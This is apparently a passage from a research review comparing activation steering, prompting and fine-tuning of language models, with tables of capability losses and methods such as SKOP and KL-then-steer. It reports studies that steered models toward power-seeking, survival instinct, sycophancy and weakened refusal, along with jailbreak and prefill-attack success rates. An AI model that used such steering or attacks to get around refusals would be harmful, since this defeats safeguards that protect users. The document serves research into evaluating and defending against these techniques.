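| | Request in the prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

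Auto Steer lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 18 points and the larger model's by 12. The loss depended heavily on the request. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, but steering it to be educational and accessible lowered accuracy to 24.7%, about the level expected from guessing.

Sprejer and colleagues attribute the loss to the steering mechanism rather than the behaviours, because prompting for the same behaviours did no harm. This argument is weak for the 70B model, since the prompts hardly changed its behaviour. The smaller model provides better evidence, because adding the request to the prompt made the behaviour stronger than Auto Steer alone did, yet accuracy rose.

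Some of the lost points may reflect missing answer tags more than lost knowledge, because a response without the required tag counted as wrong. The researchers also argue that incoherence and failed reasoning tend to occur together, but the correlation between coherence and accuracy was only about 0.3, so coherence is a poor guide to whether any one answer is right. They tested only the default steering strength, and a weaker setting might have done less damage.

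Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that changing a model's activations often made its text less coherent and worked less well than prompting.

### Mathematics and common sense

*Don't Lose Focus* reports the largest losses. The researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 9B toward power-seeking, wealth-seeking, corrigibility and truthfulness, then gave them four tests unrelated to those goals. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the ending that best fits an everyday scene, and IFBench tests whether it follows precise instructions. The scores below are averages over the four steering goals. "Query steering" changes the attention mechanism directly, and SKOP is the paper's method for limiting the damage.

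| Model | Steering | IFBench | ARC | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 9B | None | 19.8% | 59.0% | 70.2% | 79.0% |
| | CAA | 12.6% | 22.2% | 35.2% | 16.8% |
| | Query steering | 10.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% | 20.4% |
| | Query steering with SKOP | 18.0% | 56.5% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 26.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% | 75.2% |
| | CAA | 14.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 14.0% |
| | Query steering | 11.5% | 34.2% | 38.3% | 22.5% |
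| | Query steering with SKOP | 25.0% | 65.0% | 65.2% | 66.6% |

Steering with CAA lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 62 points, nearly four-fifths of the total. The test used only 100 problems, but chance can't explain a drop that large. On ARC, both models did no better than guessing when steered with CAA. A LoRA add-on trained for the same goals also lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by more than half.

### How steering disturbs attention

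An attention head weights each earlier token $j$ by comparing the current position's query vector $q$ with that token's key vector $k_j$. The score is $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1.

Query steering adds $\lambda r$ to the query, where $r$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ the strength. This changes the gap between the scores of two tokens $a$ and $b$ by

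$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d}}\; r\cdot(k_a - k_b)$$

Steering damages attention when it lowers the scores of important tokens relative to the others. Raising every score by the same amount would leave each token's share of attention unchanged. If a few important tokens receive 80% of the attention and steering lowers their scores by 1 relative to all the others, their share drops to about 60%.

In one GSM8K problem, a pizza delivery costs $15 and the customer wants to tip a fifth of that. When Llama was steered toward power-seeking, its answer was that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. At one fixed strength, query steering lowered accuracy on 100 problems from 75% to 53%. Eleven of the answers contained the false statement that information was missing, so this error can explain at most half of the drop.

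SKOP, short for steering via key-orthogonal projections, removes the part of the steering vector that does most of this damage:

1. Run 4,000 ordinary examples through the unsteered model. For each head, separate the tokens that receive 80% of the attention from the rest.
2. Subtract the keys of the second group from those of the first, and find the few directions $U$ that account for 90% of the squared size of these differences.
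3. In the 20% of heads where steering would disturb attention most, remove those directions from the vector:

$$\tilde r = r - UU^{\top}r$$

Attention can still move within each group of tokens, and the researchers think this is why the steering still works. With SKOP, the model answered 70% of the same 100 problems correctly, and only one answer wrongly claimed that information was missing. The model's power-seeking score fell only slightly, from 2.50 to 2.43 on a four-point scale.

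The researchers also tested the two parts of the vector separately, using truthfulness vectors in the 20% of Llama's attention heads most at risk. The full vectors lowered Llama's average score on HellaSwag and GSM8K from 72.9% to 43.8%. With only the part that SKOP keeps, the score fell only to 66.9%, and Llama still showed 88% of the gain in truthfulness.

SKOP does more than shorten the steering vectors. When the researchers steered all the heads but shortened the vectors in the risky heads to the length they would have under SKOP, truthfulness was about the same as with SKOP, but the average score was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. This is good evidence that disturbed attention causes much of the damage from query steering.

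It doesn't explain the losses from CAA, which changes the residual stream and so affects queries, keys and everything else a layer computes. The researchers leave that case to future work.

The 4,000 examples included 1,000 GSM8K problems, so SKOP had been prepared for one of the tests, but its protection extended to other tasks. When prepared with only reading-comprehension examples, SKOP averaged 42.7% over all four tests, compared with 55.5% when prepared with the usual mix and 26.6% for query steering without SKOP.

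### Finding facts in long texts

Steering can do more damage when the prompt is long. The same researchers hid a fact in a long text and asked Llama to find it, while steering the model to put its answer in quotation marks. The steered model found the fact 99.5% of the time in 1,000 tokens of text, but only 72.6% of the time in 16,000 tokens. At that longer length, the model found it 97.8% of the time without steering and 88.2% with SKOP. Most benchmarks use short prompts, so they would not detect this loss.

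### Writing

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They used steering vectors, made much as in CAA, to change a summary's topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level.

The summaries got worse in two stages. First, the models invented facts that suited the steering goal. In a small Llama model's unsteered summary, the airline Finnair backtracked on a claim about its flight routes after criticism on social media. When the researchers steered the model toward positive sentiment, Finnair instead won praise for reassuring its passengers. Then, at higher strengths, the text became repetitive. A Llama model steered strongly away from toxic language wrote little but the word "and".

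For each steering strength, the researchers checked their automatic measures by having a judge model rate 250 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive strengths made the language simpler.

| Steering strength | Faithful to the source | Fluent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

People separately checked summaries from Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. They found 26 statements that contradicted the source in 100 summaries steered for sentiment at strengths of 1.5 and −1.5, compared with 5 in 50 unsteered summaries. Steering for reading level produced 15 in 100, which is not clearly more than the unsteered rate. Unlike changing a summary's reading level, which requires only different words, changing its sentiment can require different facts. Most of the false statements came from the smaller model,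 and the larger model's counts are too small to rule out chance.

Larger models generally kept their quality better, as the 70B model did in the study by Sprejer and colleagues. However, A-LQR lowered MMLU scores for two larger Qwen models but not for Llama 3 8B.

Braun and colleagues reduced the damage by not steering activations that were already further in the desired direction than the average positive example, but this also weakened the intended effect. Prompting hardly affected quality, but it gave less control over the smaller models. Combining prompts with moderate steering gave the best balance of control and quality.

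### Suppressing the wrong outputs

Steering can also suppress outputs it wasn't meant to affect. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and fine-tuned models steered to reduce social bias. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. A single overall score doesn't show this difference because it doesn't separate the outputs that changed from those that didn't.

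The researchers suggest that fine-tuning concentrates a model's activations in fewer directions, so that steering against one behaviour also affects others. This hypothesis matters because most steering studies use fine-tuned chat models. The problem doesn't appear with every kind of steering. In the summarisation study, steering for topic, sentiment or reading level had little effect on the other properties until the text itself broke down.

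### Why other studies found almost no loss

Other researchers, such as Siu and colleagues, have steered models of similar size with little apparent damage to reasoning. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (2024) argues that many steering papers either don't measure lost performance or use measures that understate it. Researchers also differ in how strongly they steer and where.

| Study | Steering strength | Where the push goes | Test | Loss |
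|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | −20 to 20 | One feature at a time | Multiple choice | Little up to 5, steep beyond |
| Siu and colleagues | Limited by KL divergence | Settings that pass the KL filter | Reasoning, mostly multiple choice | Under 2% on average |
| Sprejer and colleagues | Tool's default | Several features | Multiple choice with written reasoning | 12 to 18 points |
| *Don't Lose Focus*, CAA | Whatever most increased the target behaviour | Every layer | Multiple choice, written maths and instructions | 7 to 62 points |
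| Braun and colleagues | −5 to 5 | Middle to late layers | Written summaries | Little up to 1, severe from 2 |

Steering strength best explains how much damage steering does. When Anthropic varied the strength but kept the model, features and tests the same, accuracy fell steeply only at strengths beyond 5. *Don't Lose Focus* used the strength that most increased the target behaviour and set no limit on the damage, so large losses are unsurprising.

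Steering strengths from different papers can't be compared directly, because each method has its own scale. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work in which another feature-based method preserved capabilities at strengths below 50, a limit ten times as high as Anthropic's. Auto Steer did much more damage when the request was to be educational than when it was to be concise. A difference in strength may not be the reason, but it can't be ruled out, because the tool sets its own feature values and may have used larger ones for the educational request.

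A KL filter helps mainly by excluding strong steering settings. Without their filter, Siu and colleagues often saw much larger side effects. But a large divergence doesn't always mean a model has lost knowledge. The LLaMA 7B model that Li and colleagues steered had a high KL divergence on web text, yet its MMLU score rose. Checking the quality of the text isn't enough to rule out damage, since Skifstad and colleagues did so and activation addition still lowered MMLU scores sharply.

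The form of the test matters most when the damage is moderate. When O'Brien and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B, the model could fail nearly all of GSM8K and still get about half of MMLU right. Severe damage makes multiple-choice scores collapse too, as happened with CAA on ARC and HellaSwag. Written reasoning may have helped Sprejer and colleagues find losses that an ordinary MMLU test would miss, but they didn't run the same questions without it.

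The choice of layers is hard to separate from strength, because vectors added at many layers build up if they point in similar directions. Panickssery and colleagues added their CAA vectors at one layer, while *Don't Lose Focus* adds them at every layer. The paper also applies inference-time intervention to all of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, which lowered the model's GSM8K score from 75.2% to 20.6%. Li and colleagues steered only 48 heads and found no loss on MMLU, but the two studies used different models, strengths and tests.

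*Don't Lose Focus* provides the best evidence that where steering is applied matters. In an experiment that kept the model and steering strength the same, query steering in the 20% of heads most at risk lowered Llama's scores on HellaSwag and GSM8K by an average of 29 points. Steering the other 80% lowered them by only 16 points and increased truthfulness more, from 46.1% to 58.2%, compared with 54.5% when steering the at-risk heads.

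## How far can a model be steered before the loss is too great?

Most researchers choose a steering strength by trying several, a practice that Taimeskhanov and colleagues call "ad hoc tuning". The useful range can be narrow. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful answers. At strength 1, all 313 answers were coherent but only one was harmful. At strength 3, 63 were still coherent, and at strength 5, four were.

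*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) replaces trial and error with a fixed procedure. The researcher decides in advance how much capability the model may lose, looks for the setting that changes behaviour most within that limit, and then tests it on new questions.

### Setting a budget

Raj used CAA on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The seven behaviours were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each question has two possible answers, and the behaviour score is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows the behaviour.

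The procedure has four steps:

1. Build a steering vector for each behaviour at every layer. Rescale the vectors so that all seven have the same length at a given layer.
2. Choose the layer using behaviour questions alone. Try every layer at strengths of 1 and −1, then try the nine layers around the best one at strengths from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5. Keep the layer where the largest increase and the largest decrease in the behaviour add up to the most.
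3. At that layer, measure accuracy on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag at each strength. Among the strengths that stay within the budget, choose the one that changes the behaviour most. If none does, leave the model unsteered.
4. Freeze the layer and strength, then test them on behaviour and capability questions that played no part in the choice. If the setting fails, report the failure and don't choose again.

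The last step is a safeguard because a researcher who tries many settings and keeps the best will often pick one that did well on those questions by chance.

A strength $\alpha$ is within the budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_{k}\ \text{LCB}_{95}\left[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\right] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$ and $\text{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. The rule therefore looks at the worst of the three benchmarks and assumes that the true loss is near the high end of what the data allow. Raj used budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points.

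Suppose a researcher tests a vector on 1,500 MMLU questions. At strength 1, steering turns 60 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls by 1 point. The standard error is about 0.7 points, which puts the lower bound at −2.3. The same calculation for the other strengths and benchmarks might give these invented results, all in percentage points:

| Strength | Gain in behaviour | MMLU, lower bound | ARC, lower bound | HellaSwag, lower bound |
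|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 11 | −2.3 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| 1.5 | 16 | −2.8 | −2.5 | −4.4 |
| 2 | 18 | −5.9 | −4.8 | −9.0 |

If the researcher allows a loss of at most 1 point, they would choose strength 0.5. With a limit of 3 points, they would choose strength 1, because the loss on HellaSwag at strength 1.5 is over the limit. With a limit of 5 points, they would choose strength 1.5.

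A small budget can also rule out harmless steering. If steering turned 45 right answers wrong and 45 wrong answers right, accuracy would not change, but the lower bound would be −1.2 points and the setting would fail the 1-point budget. Raj acknowledges that such uncertainty may explain some of the failures at that budget.

### How many settings passed?

Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more of the behaviour or less) make 56 combinations. The table shows how many had a usable strength and how many of those passed the final tests.

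| Budget | Steered at all | Behaviour still changed | Capability within budget | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | – | – | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages exclude combinations where the procedure chose no steering. Across all 56 combinations, the pass rates are 16%, 71% and 77%, so the 1-point budget is even more restrictive than it looks.

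Across the 109 different settings that the procedure chose, the average behavioural gain was 12.5 points on the questions used for choosing and 12.4 on new ones. Capability held up less well on new questions, especially with a budget of 1 point. This is probably because the procedure favours the strongest steering allowed, so many of its choices only just met the budget and could easily exceed it on new questions.

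Results also differed by model. At 1 point, four of Mistral's five settings passed, but none of Llama 2's three did. At 3 points, passes ranged from 8 of 14 for Mistral to 12 of 14 for Qwen. The best layers were between 11 and 16 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and between 17 and 19 of 28 in Qwen, so a layer that works in one model is only a rough guide to which will work in another.

A more thorough search might find more usable settings. The weakest nonzero strength tested was 0.5, which may have been too strong to keep many vectors within the 1-point budget. Raj also chose the layer without checking capability, so the procedure would miss a nearby layer that changed behaviour almost as much but reduced capability less.

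### Could any push have done the same?

A change in behaviour doesn't prove that the steering vector captured the behaviour. Any large enough disturbance might make a model answer differently. Raj therefore compared each of the 109 settings with 20 vectors from each of three kinds of control:

- Random vectors of the same length, which test whether the size of the push explains the effect.
- Vectors built from the same examples, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random in about half the pairs. These test whether the effect comes from the examples' general content or the way of building the vector.
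- Random vectors scaled to cause about the same KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours. These test whether the effect comes from disrupting the model's output in general.

| Vector | Average gain in behaviour | Settings where CAA clearly beat the controls |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 12.4 points | – |
| Random, same length | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72% |
| Random, same KL divergence | 0.3 points | 84% |

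"Clearly beat" means CAA's gain was above the 97.5th percentile of the control vectors' gains. Because there were only 20 controls, Raj treats this as a description rather than a formal significance test.

The results rule out the size of the added vector as the main explanation, but the averages make the controls look weaker than they are. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined similar controls for an anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B. Their random vectors were almost at right angles to the real one, but 25.3% of the vectors computed from shuffled labels had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. About as many pointed the opposite way, so the average effect of a shuffled set can be close to zero even if some of its vectors steer well. That would explain why CAA clearly beat the shuffled vectors in only 72% of Raj's settings.

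A steering vector also doesn't have to match the real one closely to work. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, vectors with a similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector had 73% of its effect at the same KL divergence. Purely random vectors still had 26.5% on average, far more than in Raj's study. Raj averaged over steering in both directions, which would largely cancel out a general disturbance that always moved answers the same way.

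None of these controls shows what the vector represents in the model. Luo and colleagues tested this in two models with 64 facts, pairing each fact with one user who was wrong about it and one who was right. They scored the answers in two ways, which gave four comparisons. The anti-sycophancy vector made the models better at resisting the mistaken user in all four, but in three it also made them worse at agreeing with the correct one, apparently because it made them more likely to contradict users in general.

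### What the protected benchmarks missed

A budget protects only the abilities that its tests measure. Raj tested the settings chosen with the 3-point budget on GSM8K's maths problems and on predicting Wikipedia text. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected tests. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

Accuracy fell by more than chance could easily explain in only 14 of the 56 GSM8K results. The other 42 don't show that the model was unharmed, because Raj used only 64 problems. If steering turned ten right answers wrong and four wrong answers right, accuracy would fall by 9 points, but the confidence interval for the change would still include zero. The average loss is stronger evidence than any single result, though all 56 results depend on the same 64 problems.

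Both losses tended to be larger when the push was long compared with the model's usual activations at that layer. The correlation was 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for GSM8K. This relative length is easy to calculate before running any benchmark, so it could give an early warning of large losses.

Steering one behaviour could also change another. Raj measured this side effect for every pair of behaviours and found that its correlation with the similarity of the two steering vectors was only 0.29. Ong and colleagues also found that similarity predicted side effects poorly.

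The effect of steering on behaviour did not always carry over to new tasks. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested each on the other subject. Sycophancy changed in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the change was clear in only nine. Hallucination vectors did better on a two-answer version of TruthfulQA, where seven of eight clearly had the intended effect.

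They failed when the models wrote their own answers. Raj gave each model 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol then rated how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without being told which were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered toward less | Unsteered | Steered toward more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
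| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering against hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more, by the judge's ratings. Refusal could be weakened but not strengthened.

These ratings also leave out some of the worst failures. Llama 3.1 never finished its answer to 7 of the 24 refusal prompts when steered toward less refusal, or to 5 of the 24 hallucination prompts when steered toward more hallucination. Raj excluded both the steered and unsteered answers to those prompts from the comparison.

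Raj did not check the judge against human raters and lists this as a limitation. This matters because Luo and colleagues compared a Gemma judge with three people on a similar task, and the judge fell well short of the accuracy they had required in advance. Raj's study also covers only one steering method and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### When the prompt changes

A developer who has fixed a steering strength can't adjust it for every new kind of prompt. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, chose one strength per model and method, then tested it against three requirements:

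- **Control:** The average probability of the intended answer must be at least 70%, and at least 15 points higher than without steering. Accuracy must rise by at least 5 points, and the effect must not vary much between questions.
- **Capability:** Average accuracy on four benchmarks, including MMLU, must not fall by more than 2 points.
- **Robustness:** When the researchers change the prompt or the data, the probability of the intended answer must stay at 80% or more of its usual level, even in the worst of six tests.

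The six tests were assigning the model a role, giving it a rule to follow, replacing the answer labels A and B with 1 and 2, translating the question into Chinese, encoding the question in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols), and building the vector from a tenth of the examples.

CAA and a probe-based method were each tested on refusal in four models against all three requirements. Both methods failed on control in every model. CAA passed on capability in all four models, while the probe-based method failed in all four, losing 5 to 11 points. Only CAA on Gemma 7B passed on robustness.

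Gemma passed even though its probability of giving the intended answer fell from 58% to 48% in the worst tests, about what guessing between two options would give. This counted as a pass because 48 is more than 80% of 58. Llama 2 7B fell from 77% to 51% and failed, although it ended up higher than Gemma.

The failures are also less serious than they seem. Seven of the eight combinations would have passed on robustness without the Base64 test, in which every score dropped to about 50%. Small models may be unable to read Base64, and Ding and colleagues give no unsteered scores that could rule this out.

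In other ways the requirement is too easy. With CAA, Llama 2 7B could drop to 62% and still pass, even though its probability was 65% before steering. A combination can therefore pass after losing everything that steering gained. The paper's hallucination results may also be unreliable, because Llama 2 7B has exactly the same scores for hallucination and corrigibility with every method, probably due to a copying error.

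Yang and colleagues avoided the baseline problem by comparing steered and unsteered models in the same language. They built vectors from English examples for Gemma 2 2B and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. With a method close to CAA, the model expressed the intended concept as strongly as in English, with a gain of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2. But relevance fell by 0.61, compared with 0.27 in English, and fluency fell by 0.58, compared with 0.26. A steering strength that keeps the loss within the budget in English may therefore exceed the budget in another language.

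### Training a model to tolerate steering

The methods so far look for a safe strength in the model as it is. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, instead changed the model so that it could take stronger steering. Their method, KL-then-steer, first trains a LoRA add-on with steering vectors switched on. The training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta^{v}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

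where $\pi_\theta^{v}$ is the model in training with vector $v$ added, $\pi_0$ is the original model without steering, and $x$ is an ordinary, harmless prompt. In other words, the model learns to answer harmless prompts as if nobody were steering it.

The researchers trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 200,000 examples. They drew vectors at random from concepts such as crime and anger, and varied each vector's strength and sign. They added no vector in an eighth of the batches, which helped preserve the model's normal performance.

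Such training doesn't entirely cancel the effect of steering. Stickland and colleagues think this is because jailbreaks look unlike the harmless prompts used in training, so the model hasn't learned to ignore steering when given one.

They then steered the model toward refusal and measured the success of ordinary jailbreaks and of prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

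| Version of Llama 2 7B | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| DPO | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
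| KL-then-steer and DPO | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

If a developer can accept a loss of 0.2 points on MT-Bench, from 6.53 to 6.33, the original model loses too much even at a steering strength of 0.25, while the trained model stays within the limit at 0.5. Training therefore widened the usable range, but at 0.75 the trained model still lost 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the original.

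The safety gains within that range were small. At strength 0.5, steering the trained model cut jailbreak success by less than three points, and the prefill attack still worked 88% of the time. Some of the improvement at 0.75 may not be real, because the judge for ordinary jailbreaks was instructed to treat nonsense as harmless.

Training with DPO alone on a mix of harmful requests and ordinary conversation made the model safer than steering did at similar quality. Combining DPO with KL-then-steer and weak steering gave slightly lower attack success and a slightly lower MT-Bench score. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is a useful addition to fine-tuning but doesn't replace it. They state in their abstract that the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the fall from 20.3% to 13.5% is only a third.

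The trained model also tolerated a different vector, intended to reduce sycophancy, which the researchers tested on TruthfulQA questions in which the user suggests an answer. At strength 1, the share of questions on which the model chose the user's answer fell from 71% to 41% for the original model and from 68% to 35% for the trained model. The trained model was also more accurate, at 41% compared with 37%, and its MT-Bench score hardly changed.

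The method's main attraction is that the developer trains the model once and can then swap vectors as new problems appear. But the training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 50 minutes for DPO, so the method loses much of the convenience of plain steering.

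## Tested side by side, does steering or fine-tuning give the better balance?

Direct comparisons have produced different winners. With about a hundred training examples, LoRA fine-tuning usually beats a plain steering vector made by averaging activations, as in CAA. Steering vectors learned through training can match or beat LoRA, and for some goals a well-written prompt beats both.

Panickssery and colleagues made an early comparison when they introduced CAA. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the kind of multiple-choice questions they had used to build their vectors, then steered the fine-tuned models. Steering still changed these models' behaviour, so a developer can combine the two methods. The comparison mainly measured how strongly each method changed the targeted behaviour, so it provides little evidence about side effects. The study also fine-tuned the models on bare answer letters,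 which developers rarely do.

### AxBench: working a topic into every answer

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, trying to make each model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary instructions. They used 500 concepts for each of two layers per model, with 144 example answers per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

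A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept ($C$), how closely it related to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it was ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. A single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0, as with the score Xenos and colleagues used. A low average can therefore mean that a method had little effect or that it ruined the text.

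The table averages the scores for each model's two layers.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Activations, through training | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | A small add-on to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
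| Average difference | Activations, along an untrained direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Activations, along the feature's direction | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The plain vector, made much like the vectors in CAA, scored less than half as high as LoRA in both models, even though Wu and colleagues picked the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept and LoRA had no strength to adjust. Full fine-tuning was tested on only 20 concepts and only in the smaller model.

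ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues invented, came much closer to LoRA. Like plain vectors, it adds a single direction to the activations, but it learns that direction from example answers. Much of LoRA's lead over plain vectors therefore seems to come from training, and less from changing weights. But training doesn't guarantee a good score, since another trained vector in the same test scored below 0.04 in both models.

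Whether fine-tuning or steering won also depends on how LoReFT is classified. It trains a change to the activations in a few dimensions without changing the original weights. Wu and colleagues classified it as fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues later classified it as steering.

The score covers little of what people mean by helpfulness. The judge was instructed to rate relevance by topic alone and disregard how informative the answer was, so a false answer could get full marks. The judge's ratings correlated with those of five people at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 among the people themselves. The judge may be as good as another human rater here, but these ratings are evidently hard to agree on.

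### Do better features close the gap?

Sparse-autoencoder features ranked near the bottom in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this was partly because the features had poor labels, which a language model had written. If a feature's label is wrong, steering with that feature produces the wrong concept and scores zero.

They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B using the tags on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums. For example, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely active in others. They dropped rare tags and features that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept the 50 best matches.

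With these features, steering scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench, though prompting still scored higher. A random sample of 100 features with the old labels scored about as badly as before, so the improvement probably came from the choice of features and labels.

These features may not be as good as LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen used LoRA's score on the original concepts rather than training it on their own. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, possibly because they are simpler, and LoRA might have improved for the same reason. Their method also starts with features that steer well and then names them, whereas a developer usually starts with a goal, which may have no matching feature. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a kind of "controlled" damage and consider it more useful for research than for products.

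### SteerScope: 23 methods and two Gemma models

Yang and colleagues extended this kind of test in a suite called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods, including two forms of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma models. None of the methods was their own, so they had less reason than most researchers to favour one.

SteerScope has 15 measures. One is the concept rating from AxBench, and eleven cover side effects: relevance, fluency, MMLU, easy problems from MATH, language understanding, IFEval, TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, attack success and over-refusal. The other three measure how well the steering effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

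To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of the measure and take the average:

$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss on measure } j}{\text{range of measure } j}$$

If relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 2, it contributes a loss of 0.20. If MMLU accuracy falls from 70% to 64%, it contributes 0.06. Improvements count as negative losses, so a gain on one measure can offset a loss on another.

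Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns a direction for every layer and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. It raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

This result depends little on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method, including LoRA and full fine-tuning, was both more effective and less harmful than prompting. When they drew the weights evenly from all possible combinations, in more than 99.8% of cases they found no such method. When nearly all the weight fell on a few measures, they found none in 89% of cases for the smaller model and 92% for the larger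 one.

The appendix allows a more detailed comparison of steering and fine-tuning. The table shows score changes from the original model on English instructions, in points on the 0-to-2 scales.

| Method | 2B: concept gain | 2B: relevance loss | 2B: fluency loss | 9B: concept gain | 9B: relevance loss | 9B: fluency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
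| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |

A-PSR made the 9B model express the concept far more strongly than LoRA did, with almost the same losses. In the 2B model, A-PSR had a larger effect than LoRA but also larger losses, so neither method is clearly better there. LoRA clearly beat the plain vector in the 9B model. In the 2B model, the plain vector lost slightly less relevance than LoRA, but it had less than a third of the effect and made the text much less fluent.

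Full fine-tuning reduced relevance far more than LoRA did in both models, for a similar gain. This is weak evidence against full fine-tuning, because Yang and colleagues trained it on only 20 concepts to save computing power. Its rows in the table cover 13 and 15 of those concepts, compared with 50 concepts in the other rows.

The evidence on capability, truthfulness and safety is less specific, because Yang and colleagues show those results in graphs, without tables, and their written conclusions mostly compare steering with prompting. They report that methods rank differently on different measures. In the 9B model, most rankings broadly agreed, but the ranking on over-refusal had little or no relation to the others and sometimes ran opposite to them. A method that preserves knowledge may therefore still make a model refuse harmless requests.

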